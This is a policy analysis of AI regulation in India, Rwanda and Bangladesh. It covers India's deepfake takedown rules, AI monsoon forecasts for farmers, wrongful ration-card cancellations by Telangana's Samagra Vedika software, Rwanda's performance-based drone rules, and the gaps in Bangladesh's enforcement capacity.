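The synthetic media rules amend India's 2021 rules for online platforms. The IT ministry issued them on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later, according to Bar and Bench (2026). Platforms must label AI-made or AI-altered material that looks real, and remove unlawful content within three hours of an order from a court or the authorities. The earlier limit was 36 hours, and the limit for complaints about intimate images or impersonation is two hours, according to Singh's *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (2026). The definition of synthetic media excludes routine editing and good-faith educational work, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*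 (2026).

A platform that fails to comply can lose its "safe harbour", the legal immunity for material that users post. That could cost a large company far more than a fine. The deadline is hardest on small companies, because keeping one moderator on duty around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or more than four full-time employees. Singh also reports that free-speech advocates worry that platforms rushing to meet the deadline will rely on automated filters and delete satire or political commentary along with the deepfakes.

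The EU's AI Act also requires labels, but it has no three-hour deadline for removal. European law sets a fixed one-hour limit for terrorist content, but India, which has no AI law, has a tougher deadline for deepfakes than the EU does.

Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported in August that India's IT ministry might require platforms to follow its advisories, codes of practice and guidelines or risk legal action. Officials could then make such guidance binding on platforms without going to Parliament each time. Kenya's bill raised a similar problem by attaching criminal penalties to guidelines that the Commissioner could rewrite.

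Data protection law will cover more kinds of AI. Under India's 2023 privacy act, an organisation that uses personal data to make a decision about someone must ensure that the data is complete, accurate and consistent. Large data holders that the government designates must also check that their algorithms do not threaten people's rights. But the act lets the state process personal data for subsidies and benefits without fresh consent, and lets the government exempt public bodies on grounds such as security and public order. The main duties will not start until May 2027, under the timetable set in November 2025.

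### What companies promised in New Delhi

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the latest in a series of international meetings that began in Britain in 2023 with a focus on safety. Brookings (2026), an American think tank, saw the New Delhi meeting as a shift from safety towards adoption and development. Vaishnaw announced its main agreement with industry, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, on 19 February. Companies made two voluntary promises:

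- to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use AI, which could inform policy on jobs and other matters
- to strengthen evaluations of how well models work in different languages and cultural settings

Vaishnaw named four Indian participants, the developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. He described the foreign participants only as "leading frontier AI companies". The heads of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and Meta's chief AI officer posed for a photograph with Prime Minister Narendra Modi (Asianet Newsable, 2026), but their presence in it does not show that their companies signed.

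Neither promise commits a company to test for catastrophic risks or to hold back a dangerous model. The promise on languages addresses the gap that European testing leaves in languages such as Bengali and Telugu. A model that refuses to help with a crime when asked in English may be more likely to help when asked in another language, and a medical chatbot may give worse advice. But the announcement set no minimum number of languages, no deadline and no penalty, so a company could keep the promise with very little work.

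The commitments are separate from the New Delhi Declaration, a statement by governments on spreading AI's benefits. The declaration's supporters include 89 countries and the EU, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

In the summer of 2025, the agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers AI forecasts of when the monsoon rains would reach them, up to four weeks ahead. Farmers without irrigation have to time their sowing carefully, because seeds sown after an early shower can die if a dry spell follows, and waiting too long uses up part of the growing season. The University of Chicago's Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative, which ran the programme with the ministry, estimates that the season is crucial for more than 100 million Indian farmers.

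The researchers first tested how well six AI weather models and one conventional model predicted when lasting rain would begin in each locality, because farmers' decisions depend on it. They checked the predictions against rain-gauge records going back more than a century. According to the University of Chicago, the best models were Google's NeuralGCM and one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. NeuralGCM combines physical equations with machine learning (Graham and Hoyer, 2025, *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions*).

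The team then blended the two models with a statistical model based on past rainfall. That statistical model updates its probabilities as the season goes on. Suppose the records for a district give a 20% chance that the monsoon arrives in each of five weeks. If the first week passes without it, 80% of the original probability remains, and each later week now has a chance of:

0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 25%

The AI models add information about the weather now forming, which can shift probability from one week to another. A farmer watching the sky makes roughly the same adjustment. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, a paper on the system, reports that the blend gave better longer-range forecasts than any of its parts or a simple average of models. The blend also predicted the unusual dry period of early summer 2025.

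There is less evidence on what farmers did with the messages. The ministry later told Parliament that in telephone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, between 31% and 52% of farmers reported changing their planting decisions, mainly the timing of land preparation and sowing. The surveys had no comparison group and did not measure harvests or income. An earlier randomised trial in 250 villages in Telangana, led by the economist Fiona Burlig, provides better evidence that such forecasts can matter, though it used a different forecast. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted about a fifth less land, and those who got good news spent more on their crops. The trial supports the idea behind the 2025 programme but cannot show how much the 38 million farmers gained.

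EU-style duties would not have delayed these forecasts, because Annex III does not cover weather prediction and rain forecasts do not determine anyone's access to a job or a benefit. Kenya's bill might have delayed them, because it names agriculture as a high-risk sector. Even a six-week delay would have mattered, since a forecast that arrives after sowing is no use to farmers until the following year.

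The forecasts can still do harm, because a faulty one could mislead a whole region at once, while a farmer's own bad guess ruins one field. If a faulty forecast led a tenth of the recipients to sow at the wrong time, 3.8 million farms would be affected. The safeguard in 2025 was the researchers' comparison with old rainfall records, which no AI law required. India's guidelines played no part either, because the committee published them after the monsoon ended. They could help the next such project, since they recommend wider access to datasets and computing power. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, a 2026 paper on monsoon forecasting, argues that open-source AI models run so much faster than conventional ones that poorer countries could produce their own forecasts.

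### How Samagra Vedika took away ration cards

Since about 2016, the southern Indian state of Telangana has used software called Samagra Vedika to check who qualifies for welfare. It links records from around 30 government departments to build a profile of each family. A family that appears to own a car, for example, can lose the card that entitles it to subsidised food.

Samagra Vedika uses entity resolution, which means deciding whether records in different databases belong to the same person. Names, addresses and spellings vary, so the matches are uncertain. In January 2024 Al Jazeera reported on Bismillah Bee, a widow in a Hyderabad slum. The system had tagged her husband, a rickshaw puller, as a car owner, apparently by confusing him with a man of a similar name. The family was refused subsidised food while he was dying of cancer.

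Even fairly accurate matching can produce many such mistakes, because most poor families do not own a car. Take a million families with ration cards, of whom 30,000 own one. Suppose the software finds 90% of the owners and wrongly matches only 1% of the rest:

- car owners correctly flagged: 30,000 × 0.90 = 27,000
- other families wrongly flagged: 970,000 × 0.01 = 9,700

About 26% of the flagged families would then be innocent. These figures are illustrative because the state has not published the system's real error rates. Amnesty International had to study the technology in 2024 without access to the software.

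Al Jazeera found that Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected about 142,000 new applications, without giving notice. Some of the cancellations came before the software was in use, so it cannot have caused them all. Many others were probably justified, because the rolls contained duplicates and families who no longer qualified. Officials defended the system as a way to keep ineligible people from taking food meant for the poor.

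In April 2022 India's Supreme Court, in a case brought by the activist S. Q. Masood, ordered the state to check the cancelled cards by visiting people. Almost 492,000 families asked for a new check. By July officials had processed 205,734 of these and found 15,471 families eligible, or 7.5%. If that rate held for all 1.86 million cancellations, about 140,000 cards would have been wrongly cancelled. This estimate is uncertain because the families who applied were not a random sample. Some with a good claim had probably died, moved or given up, and a family eligible in 2022 may not have been eligible when it lost its card.

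### Would either approach have caught the error?

Software that public authorities use to grant or withdraw essential benefits is high-risk under the AI Act. A European version of Samagra Vedika would need checks on its data, a declared level of accuracy and human oversight. The welfare office would have to assess the effect on people's rights before first use, tell applicants that it was using such a system, and explain a refusal if they asked. The supplier might argue that none of these duties apply because matching names by fixed rules is not AI. That argument would be weaker if the software had learned from data how to match records.

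Officials could have tested the system properly by visiting a random 1,000 of the families it flagged before cancelling anything. Twenty officials making five visits a day could have finished in ten working days. With a true error rate of 7.5%, they would have found about 75 mistakes, with a margin of error of less than two percentage points. The state would have lost two weeks of savings but would have learned that thousands of families were about to lose their food by mistake.

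However, the EU AI Act does not require home visits, and human oversight can fail. Al Jazeera reported that Telangana officials often trusted the software even when families brought evidence against it. European rules would have made the error much easier to find, mainly by requiring officials to tell families why they had been refused, but a department that wanted to shorten its welfare rolls could still have ignored the warnings.

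India's guidelines would do less. The committee recommends complaint channels in several languages, human review at critical points and public reports on risks, all of which would have helped Bee. It even suggests making complaint procedures mandatory. But the guidelines cannot bind a state government, and the committee observes that public officials often lack the technical knowledge to evaluate the AI they buy. From May 2027 the privacy act's accuracy duty could do more, if the authorities are willing to enforce it against a state government.

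### Why the government changed its mind

The committee avoided a law because it wanted India to use AI widely for growth and public services while the industry was still young, and because it preferred to collect evidence of harm before writing rules. PIB (2026), the government's press office, linked this approach to the national aim of becoming a developed country by 2047. In December 2025 the government told the upper house of Parliament that existing laws and sector regulators could provide most of the regulation needed, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

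The Samagra Vedika case gives some support to this argument, because existing law provided a remedy through a court order that did not rely on any AI act. But the order came about six years after the state began using the software, and a family cannot go without food that long while a case reaches the Supreme Court. A law that requires checks in advance is most useful where the harm cannot be repaired afterwards.

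Waiting for evidence has a similar weakness. The committee proposed a national database of AI incidents, to which organisations would report their own failures without fear of penalties. Airlines have learned a lot from such reporting. But a welfare office that believes its software is right has nothing to report, and in Telangana activists, reporters and judges brought the mistakes to light. The committee also cited the central bank committee's advice to be "tolerant" of first-time errors by AI in finance. That may be reasonable for a bank that refunds a mistaken charge, but it would be a poor rule for a system that decides who gets food rations.

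Officials were reconsidering this choice within eight months. IT secretary S. Krishnan said in July 2026 that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", The Pioneer reported. The committee had already listed new laws among its long-term options. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, focused on safety and deepfakes, and said that industry should take primary responsibility for the risks, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Two weeks later he asked the countries with the strongest AI industries to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology, while India's foreign minister had used the UN debate in September to defend each country's right to its own models.

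The paper's contents are unknown because it had still not appeared on 6 December, when Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the ministry's explanation for the delay. Vaishnaw has spoken about deepfakes, cyberattacks, banking and insurance, but apparently not about the software that state governments use to decide who receives food. A short clause could cover this software by requiring officials to notify a family and check the facts in person before they cancel a ration card.

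## Rwanda's own safety rules for delivery drones

In January 2018 Rwanda's cabinet approved safety rules for drones that fly automatically beyond their operator's sight. The EU's common drone rules began to apply almost three years later. Rwanda is a low-income country, and a Californian company, Zipline, was already flying blood to its rural hospitals. Zipline's drones are small aircraft that follow planned routes automatically. Aviation law covers them, and they are not frontier AI, but the way Rwanda tried regulating them might also suit some uses of AI.

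### A safety target instead of a list of equipment

Aviation authorities traditionally certify an aircraft against detailed technical requirements, which takes time. By the time Amazon got clearance for one delivery drone, the company was already several versions ahead, according to Russo and Wolf (2019), in *What the world can learn from Rwanda's approach to drones*. Under performance-based regulation, the government sets a safety standard for the flight and the operator explains how it will meet it. In Rwanda this works roughly as follows:

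1. The operator describes the flight. The Rwanda Civil Aviation Authority's *UAS Concept of Operation form* asks where the drone will go, who will control it, whether it will pass over people and what happens if it loses contact.
2. The operator assesses the risks and lists the measures that reduce them.
3. Officials decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is too high, they can discuss changes with the operator, such as backup systems, more training or an extra pilot.
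4. If they are satisfied, they issue an operator certificate. The operator also needs an activity permit before it starts flying.
5. The operator reports any accident within 24 hours and files a further report every quarter.

A simplified calculation shows how this leaves the choice of equipment open. Suppose the limit is one death on the ground per million flight hours, and a drone crashes once every 10,000 hours. The expected number of deaths per flight hour is:

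crashes per hour × people in the crash area × chance that a person who is hit dies

| Flight | People in the crash area | Chance of death if hit | Deaths per million flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over farmland | 0.01 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Over a town | 0.2 | 50% | 10 |
| Over a town, with a parachute | 0.2 | 2% | 0.4 |

These figures are illustrative. The drone can cross farmland as it is, but over a town it would exceed the limit tenfold. The company could add a parachute, fly around the town or build a more reliable drone. A rule requiring parachutes on every drone would also burden operators who fly only over farmland.

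### How Rwanda arrived at its rules

When Rwanda's aviation authority issued its first drone regulations in 2015, international standards did not exist yet, so officials registered every drone in the country and borrowed from the EU's aviation safety agency and JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators. These first regulations were not performance-based. *Rwanda's UAS Regulations* (Mutabaruka, 2018), a presentation by the authority's head of aviation safety, describes this history.

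The 2015 rules made no provision for the highly automated flights beyond the operator's sight that Zipline proposed, so the government classed Zipline's drones as state aircraft and allowed them to make only emergency deliveries. According to the World Economic Forum's *Advanced Drone Operations Toolkit* (2018), the aviation authority had to approve every route and every hospital. The EastAfrican's *Rwanda skies now open for commercial drone flyers* (2018) therefore overstated the case when it described the company's operations up to then as unregulated.

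The authority also had to accept an aircraft that no pilot could take over in flight. Zipline argued that rural air traffic was so sparse that the risk of a collision would be negligible even if its drones couldn't detect other aircraft. It gave air traffic controllers a basic tracking system and showed officials that the drones could hold an assigned altitude along a planned route. In another test, a drone had to circle for an hour and still deliver the blood in good condition. Officials inspected the site and the training of the staff who supervise the flights. The process took about 18 months, and President Paul Kagame launched the service in October 2016.

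In 2017 a taskforce of aviation officials, technology ministry staff and World Economic Forum advisers began meeting every week. Their work became Rwanda's general drone rules, Part 27 of its aviation regulations, which sort drone operations into basic, specific and complex. The method for assessing risk drew heavily on an early version developed by Switzerland's aviation office. Most rich countries had not yet adopted this method when Rwanda borrowed it, and Rwanda had already tried something similar on a delivery service it wanted.

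Much of the praise for the rules comes from the Forum, which helped write them. But the Forum also reports that the new rules slowed Zipline's work for a time, and that a planned expansion from 21 delivery sites to 473 meant almost 500 new risk reviews. Zipline's chief operating officer, Will Hetzler, expected these reviews to take five years, or about two a week for a single company.

A country can borrow another's framework and still write very different rules, as neighbouring Tanzania did. In October 2018 a Tanzanian aviation official said the country was using Rwanda's rules as a model. Six weeks later Tanzania published rules that greatly extended official control over drones, according to *Making space for drones* (Lockhart, While and colleagues, 2021). Tanzania's regulators were worried about safety and had one radar station, which covered a quarter of the country's airspace. In Rwanda,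 by contrast, the president's office had backed medical drone deliveries from the start.

Rwanda's rules have been harder on small operators than on Zipline. The 2018 reform removed a requirement for $1 million of liability insurance, which operators had mostly ignored. But The EastAfrican reported that a certificate cost about $58 for each day of flying, so a photographer who worked 100 days a year would pay about $5,800. Pilots also needed a licence, but nobody in the country offered the training. Several years later, The New Times' *Why Drone Use is Tightly Regulated* reported a Kigali videography lecturer's complaint that many videographers still could not afford to train abroad. Anyone who flies without authorisation faces three to five years in prison, more than the maximum in Kenya's AI bill.

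Some local firms still grew. Charis, a Rwandan company that began by photographing weddings from the air, made more than 1,200 flights in 2018, mapping over 20,000 hectares.

### What the deliveries achieved

Researchers in Canada and Rwanda published an evaluation of the drone blood deliveries in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2022. They used records from 20 health facilities for 2015 to 2019. Drones delivered 12,733 orders from March 2017 onward, and 43% of them were emergencies.

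| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average time for an emergency delivery by drone | 49.6 minutes |
| Time saved, using the regional blood centre's estimates of driving times | 79 minutes |
| Time saved, using Google Maps | 98 minutes |
| Range of average savings between facilities | 3 to 211 minutes |
| Fall in expired blood units | 7.1 a month, or 67% after a year |

UBC News' *Drones get blood to patients faster—and reduce waste* (2022), from the Canadian researchers' university, presented these results as a clear success, but the study has limits. Nobody timed a van and a drone on the same order, so the road times are estimates, while the drone times came from the operator. The finding on expired blood comes from comparing trends before and after the drones arrived, and other changes in how hospitals managed blood could explain part of it. The 95% confidence interval is also wide, from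 2.4 to 11.8 fewer expired units a month. The researchers did not measure whether more patients survived and left open whether the service was worth its cost.

*Last-Mile Delivery in Healthcare*, a newer paper by Jeon, Lucarelli and colleagues, did look at survival. Hospitals joined the drone service at different times, so the paper compares changes in deaths at hospitals that had drones with changes at those still waiting. If deaths fell from 20 to 8 at a hospital with drones and from 20 to 16 at one without, this method would attribute eight of the 12 fewer deaths to the drones, because the other four would probably have been avoided anyway.

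Measured this way, deaths in hospital fell by 51% among women with severe bleeding after childbirth and by 30% among trauma patients, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Rwanda Is Using Drones to Improve Health Care*. Wasted blood fell by 40%. The drop in deaths was concentrated at hospitals close to the drone ports. These hospitals also gave more transfusions, especially of platelets and plasma, which Rwandan hospitals cannot keep in stock. This pattern makes it more likely that faster blood deliveries saved the patients. It also means that distant hospitals can get blood sooner without much improvement in survival.

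*Mapping the research landscape of UAV- and eVTOL-enabled emergency medical services*, a 2026 review, treated the 51% figure as unconfirmed because it had not yet appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. A peer-reviewed paper has since reported the figure, but one of its five authors works for Rwanda's health ministry, a partner in the programme.

Neither evaluation examined accidents. The aviation authority receives the accident reports, and the World Economic Forum says that officials and Zipline keep count of incidents. Another government thinking of copying the rules should ask for those counts, because a short record can make drones look safer than they are. Even if none of the 12,733 deliveries had hurt anyone, the injury rate could still be as high as about one in 4,200 deliveries, at 95% confidence. Zipline has made roughly two million deliveries in six countries. If none of those had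 hurt anyone, the upper limit would fall to about one in 670,000.

### Ugwumba's objection and the dependence on Zipline

African governments often justify technology policy by its contribution to development. The legal scholar Ugwumba, in *Why ‘Development’ Is the Wrong Regulatory Concept for African AI Governance*, argues that this concept gives regulators nothing to apply. A useful legal concept should help officials classify cases, design institutions and judge results, but "development" can justify both sides of most disputes. In its AI strategy, for example, the African Union asks foreign partners to help speed up the use of AI and also warns that foreign AI may undermine national sovereignty.

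Ugwumba adds that the word makes regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules meant for them, look like aid. The main example is Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy. Its drafters took guidance from a Google report recommending that governments put cloud services first, which would benefit Google's cloud business. The strategy lists Google among the supporters of Nigerian AI and has no category for companies the state should regulate. Ugwumba wants governments to set objectives they can be shown to have missed, such as equal minimum pay for outsourced AI workers and people in similar domestic jobs.

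The argument is persuasive about strategies, which are soft law, but less so about legislation, because a parliament can follow a vague strategy with a precise act. Ugwumba mentions Rwanda only in passing, so its drone rules are a fair test of how widely the argument applies.

Rwandans do describe the drones as a tool for development, as in *How Rwanda Turned Drones Into a Development Tool* (2026), an opinion piece carried by allAfrica. But while Rwanda wanted the service for development, its aviation authority judged the flights by their risk. On safety, Rwanda largely did what Ugwumba recommends.

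Zipline had influence. Hetzler explained that the company first finds a local institution to champion its case, rather than approaching an aviation regulator as a foreign firm. In Rwanda, that institution was the health ministry. Zipline also worked out operating procedures with the regulator. That is close enough to cause concern, but the regulator had no experience with such aircraft and had to learn from somebody. Zipline then had to submit hundreds of routes for review, which suggests that it was not writing its own rules.

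Ugwumba's objection is stronger when applied to Rwanda's dependence on one supplier. About 75% of the blood delivered outside Kigali, the capital, travels by drone, according to AABB News' *Eliminating the World's Blood Deserts Through Technology* (2024). Drone News Africa's *Drone technology and the law in Rwanda, Tanzania* says Zipline has a "monopolistic position as a trusted service provider". A limit on crash risk does not control the company's prices or ensure that deliveries continue if it leaves.

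The drones' success has deepened this dependence. Hospitals with drone deliveries hold 63% less red blood cell stock than before, because they can reorder so quickly. For example, a hospital that uses ten units a day and used to keep 100 could have lasted ten days without a delivery, but with 37 units it would run out in less than four. The funding is partly foreign too. *They're a world leader in using drones for healthcare* (Tanis, 2026) reported in August that the Trump administration was giving the drone effort a major grant while cutting other aid to Rwanda.

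"Development" does not specify how much dependence is too much, but a measurable target could set the limit. The health ministry could require every hospital to be able to get emergency blood by road within three hours if the drones stop, and test this twice a year. Zipline's contract could require it to keep the ports running for a set period if it withdrew.

### What would carry over to AI

Rwanda's rules let the operator choose the method, but the regulator decides whether the result is safe enough. This is the part of the Rwandan approach most worth copying. California's SB 53, by contrast, lets developers set their own safety standards.

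Rwanda's approach suits rules on particular uses of AI better than rules on general-purpose models. A drone operator has to describe the people, place, purpose and equipment involved, and a city that controls its traffic lights with software could do the same. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list every purpose that its customers will find. Telangana's welfare department, by contrast, could have followed a rule that at most one in every 100 families flagged by its software could be eligible. Officials could have used better matching, home visits or both to meet that limit, but would have had to meet it before cancelling any cards.

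Somebody would still have to choose the limit, which is harder for AI than for drones. Nearly everyone agrees that a drone should not fall on people, but a lender, a borrower and a central bank may disagree about how many creditworthy applicants a credit-scoring system should be allowed to refuse, or whether its error rate should be the same for men and women. Setting a number would at least make the disagreement explicit.

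Drone failures are also easy to notice, because a crash leaves wreckage and a hospital notices when its blood does not arrive. When welfare software wrongly refuses people benefits, the errors can stay hidden for years, as they did in Telangana, so a regulator has to look for them, for example by checking some decisions every month.

Rwanda's regulator also had few operators to oversee. In the first years only Zipline and Charis had gained access to the airspace, and the authority still faced years of route reviews. But thousands of firms may use AI in lending, hiring and health care, and each update can change how a system behaves, so a small regulator could approve systems individually only for the few uses where a mistake does serious and lasting harm.

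The state's physical control of drones is the hardest condition to reproduce with AI. Rwanda registered every drone, and its police quickly stopped unapproved flights. Lockhart and colleagues think this tight control helped make the delivery network possible. A government cannot stop people from downloading an open-weight model in the same way, and the surveillance needed to try would probably do more harm than most of the models would.

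When Zipline arrived, Rwanda already had an aviation authority with inspectors and the power to ground an aircraft. Rwanda has not yet built an equivalent authority for AI. Its cabinet approved a national AI policy in April 2023 that focuses on problems such as access to health care, farm productivity and rural services. The policy would cost an estimated $76.5 million over five years, but the government had raised only $1.2 million, or 1.6%, by the end of 2023, according to *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026). The Responsible AI Office that was meant to oversee the work had still not opened in April 2026. Many other developing countries also have a shortage of regulators.

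## Bangladesh and the capacity to enforce

On 28 January 2026, two weeks before a general election, Bangladesh's interim government published a draft AI policy modelled partly on the EU AI Act. The draft proposed seven regulatory bodies. The government that won the election is now working on its own policy, and the country still has no AI regulator. Bangladesh has more than 170 million people and an average income of about $2,800 a year. It is a good place to test the common argument that countries need local rules because a state with few regulators cannot enforce European ones.

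### A draft overtaken by an election

After an uprising removed Sheikh Hasina in 2024, the economist Muhammad Yunus led the interim government. In December 2025 its top ICT official promised to finish the AI policy before the election, according to DigiBanglaTech's *National AI Policy to Be Finalized Ahead of Election* (2025). Officials were still asking the public for comments at the end of January (DigiBanglaTech, *Draft National AI Policy Released for Public Review and Feedback*, 2026).

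*Bangladesh's AI Moment* (Wasif, 2026) traces the four risk tiers in Bangladesh's draft AI policy to the EU AI Act. The draft would ban social scoring, real-time biometric surveillance in public places and AI-enabled weapons. High-risk systems, in areas such as health care, policing and credit, would need human oversight and an "algorithmic impact assessment", a study of how the system could harm people. *Draft AI policy targets innovation, better public services* (Hasan) reports that deployers of high-risk systems would be liable for harm regardless of intent, and that a permanent AI act would replace the policy in 2030.

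Chowdhury and Das, two former Bangladeshi civil servants, counted the seven bodies. Two of them matter most for enforcement:

- The National Data Governance and Innovation Agency would coordinate the work, while existing ministries supervised AI in their own sectors.
- The Independent Oversight Committee would audit systems for bias and could recommend suspending those that violated people's rights. Chowdhury and Das describe its powers as quasi-judicial, meaning somewhat like a court's, but a power to recommend leaves the decision to somebody else.

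Wasif found in January that the agency was not yet operating and that the draft gave no timetable for setting it up. The committee needed an act of Parliament that nobody had written. The draft promised an innovation fund of 2 to 2.5 billion taka (about $16–20 million) through 2030 for research and commercial products, but there is no sign of a similar sum for inspectors.

Officials have since given confusing accounts of the policy's progress. In July the technology minister, Fakir Mahbub Anam, told a conference in Shanghai that work on it was moving quickly, according to the state news agency (BSS, *Bangladesh formulating human-centric national AI Policy*, 2026). Three weeks later an adviser to the prime minister said the work would begin in the last quarter of the year (BSS, *Rehan Asif Asad outlines govt’s five priorities for ICT, telecom*, 2026). On 5 November President Mirza Fakhrul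 Islam Alamgir said it had begun (The Bangladesh Today, *President calls for making Bangladesh capable of AI adoption, innovation*, 2026).

The new government has probably started over. The president's outline, which emphasizes human rights and risk-based rules, is close to the January draft, so much of the text may survive, though the seven bodies may not.

### Five parts of regulatory capacity

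The criteria in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) include whether a country's institutions have enough power, independence, resources and coordination. Considering each of a regulator's tasks separately also helps, because a state can be good at one and unable to do another.

| Part of capacity | What an EU-style high-risk regime needs | What Bangladesh has |
|---|---|---|
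| Drafting | A statute, guidance and technical standards | Experienced drafters, but an unfinished AI policy |
| Technical testing | People who can check a system's error rate and training data | Few specialists in government |
| Inspection | Officials who visit companies, demand records and follow up complaints | About a dozen officials expected at first |
| Sanction | Power to fine companies or withdraw systems, and courts that uphold it | No general AI penalties |
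| Independence | Authority over ministries and police as well as companies | Little, judging by the data protection law |

Drafting capacity is not Bangladesh's main shortage. The interim government issued 133 ordinances in about 18 months, and Parliament has since turned many of them into permanent law. BSS reported that these include the Personal Data Protection Bill, and that a minister also took the National Data Management Bill through Parliament. For the AI policy, the government could call on national experts and on Nazam Laila, a researcher who had studied AI in Bangladesh's gig economy at SOAS in London. Germany's development agency and UNESCO also helped.

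Technical testing is scarcer. Chowdhury and Das expect the new data agency to start with officials on temporary assignment from the ICT ministry, most of whom know nothing about machine learning. But some of the most useful tests need surveyors more than engineers. According to MEA Tech Watch's *World Bank*, a summary of the Bank's report on AI in Bangladesh, one study used mobile phone data to identify households in the country that qualified for welfare, and found only 32% of them. A welfare office could detect such a failure by interviewing a random sample of 400 eligible families and checking how many the system had found. The result would be accurate to within about five percentage points, and a national statistics office already knows how to run such a survey.

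Penalties for breaking a law often take effect later than the duties it imposes. The interim government's data protection ordinance took effect in October 2025 without its sections on complaints and offences, according to Greenleaf and Al Razi in *Bangladesh’s unconventional data privacy Ordinance*. Companies therefore had duties under the ordinance but could not yet be penalised under it for breaching them.

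Independence may be the hardest part to acquire, because a government has to give up some control to create it. In 2026 people were openly selling the national voter register, including names, birth dates and home addresses, on Facebook for 30 to 250 taka ($0.25 to $2). Anyone investigating the leak would need to question state bodies that hold or use the register. But the data protection law relies on an enforcement body that "cannot fully investigate the government that created it", according to a Daily Star report quoted in IANS's *Bangladesh's data protection law lacks power to protect citizen data* (2026).

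Rights groups are also pressing for change. In September 2026, the Global Network Initiative, a coalition that includes technology companies and rights groups, published a brief on independent regulation in Bangladesh (Anjum, 2026, *GNI Releases Policy Brief on Independent Regulation for Bangladesh’s Digital Future*). Several organisations urged the government to "restore the safeguards that have been stripped away" in an open letter carried in Access Now's *Supporting a progressive digital reform agenda for Bangladesh*.

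An EU-style high-risk regime needs all five parts, because it covers public bodies as well as companies and depends on documents that somebody has to check. More money would pay for engineers and inspectors, but it would not give them the power to investigate the police. Kenya and Uganda passed similar data protection laws in the same year, and much of the difference in their records since then came from their courts.

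### How large the gap is

| Body | Staff or money |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | About 140 staff |
| Bangladesh's data governance agency | About a dozen officials expected at the start |
| Rwanda's Responsible AI Office | Not open in April 2026; under 2% of the AI policy's cost raised by the end of 2023 |
| Ghana's Responsible AI Office | Did not exist in April 2026, two and a half years after the launch of the strategy that promised it |

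All of these figures come from Chowdhury and Das. They show a large gap, but the AI Office is an imperfect comparison. Its main job is to supervise general-purpose models, while authorities in the 27 member states, whose staff are not included in the 140, will supervise most banks, hospitals and employers that use high-risk systems. Europe has had trouble too, since only eight member states had designated their authorities by the August 2025 deadline.

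Developing countries also differ from one another, and a law that Brazil could enforce reasonably well might be unworkable in Bangladesh. Brazil's government provided for 200 specialist posts at its data protection authority in 2025, though it still has to fill them.

The number of staff a regulator needs depends heavily on how many systems it supervises. Suppose, for illustration, that officials spend four days reading each impact assessment, inspect one system in ten for 20 days each, and receive complaints about one system in three, with each complaint taking five days to investigate.

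| Task | Working days for 300 systems | Working days for 3,000 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Reading impact assessments | 1,200 | 12,000 |
| Inspections | 600 | 6,000 |
| Complaints | 500 | 5,000 |
| Total | 2,300 | 23,000 |
| Officials needed, at 220 days a year each | 10 | 105 |

A dozen trained officials could just about supervise 300 systems if they had no other work, but not 3,000. A high-risk tier covering health, employment, policing, credit and public services could easily reach that number in a country of Bangladesh's size. Chowdhury and Das recommend starting with two or three sectors, which would cut the workload far more than hiring a few more people.

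*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest international comparison. Researchers in every region collected more than 68,000 pieces of data on 135 countries, covering November 2023 to September 2025. Seventeen indicators deal with AI policies. For each policy, the researchers recorded whether it was binding, whether it had a budget and a body to carry it out, and whether there was evidence it had been implemented. They scored countries out of 100 and deducted points where a government itself used AI in ways they considered unacceptable. The average score was about 35.

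Of the 135 governments, 126 had made some commitment to responsible AI, but only 28 had built an independent oversight body. When a country in what Adams and colleagues call the Global South had an active policy on a topic, that policy was binding in 22% of cases, compared with 58% in the Global North. The EU AI Act accounted for about two-thirds of the enforceable protections added since the first edition.

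That last figure needs some care because the Act applies directly in 27 countries, so one law can improve many national results. Its high-risk duties do not start until December 2027, so a protection can be binding in law before any company has to provide it. The data also predates Vietnam's AI law.

The researchers found evidence that governments were carrying out their policies in 45% of cases in the Global South, against 55% worldwide. If that 45% and the 22% for binding rules refer to the same set of cases, at least half of the policies being carried out in the Global South were not binding. Non-binding policies evidently get some results there. But AI literacy was the most widespread topic in the index, and implementation can mean running a training course, which does not show that a government would enforce a duty against a bank.

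In a foreword to the index, Vilas Dhar, who heads a foundation that funds AI projects, argues that these countries have few binding rules because they lack bargaining power, not because they lack capacity. He says they depend on technology they cannot replace, and points out that Peru has written one of the most comprehensive binding AI laws in the Global South. This plausibly explains why a small state hesitates to confront a frontier developer. It doesn't explain why fewer than one in five governments require disclosure of their own AI use, since no foreign company is preventing them.

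### Does low capacity favour local rules?

Nigerian lawyers tend to prefer AI rules adapted to their country over the direct adoption of foreign ones, according to Okoro, Mackenzie and Radeljić (2026), in *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries*. The study drew on answers from 27 lawyers, collected between February and June 2024, and a discussion with seven others that December. The participants also had limited confidence in Nigeria's institutions and worried about privacy.

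The study is a useful record of professional opinion but weak evidence about what works. The 27 lawyers volunteered from a WhatsApp group of about 400 (roughly 7%) who had all qualified between 2005 and 2007. Their "interviews" were written answers to an online form. Okoro and colleagues recruited the other seven participants at a professional conference. They did not set out to include regulators, start-ups or people whom an automated system had refused a loan, and they do not claim that the sample is representative.

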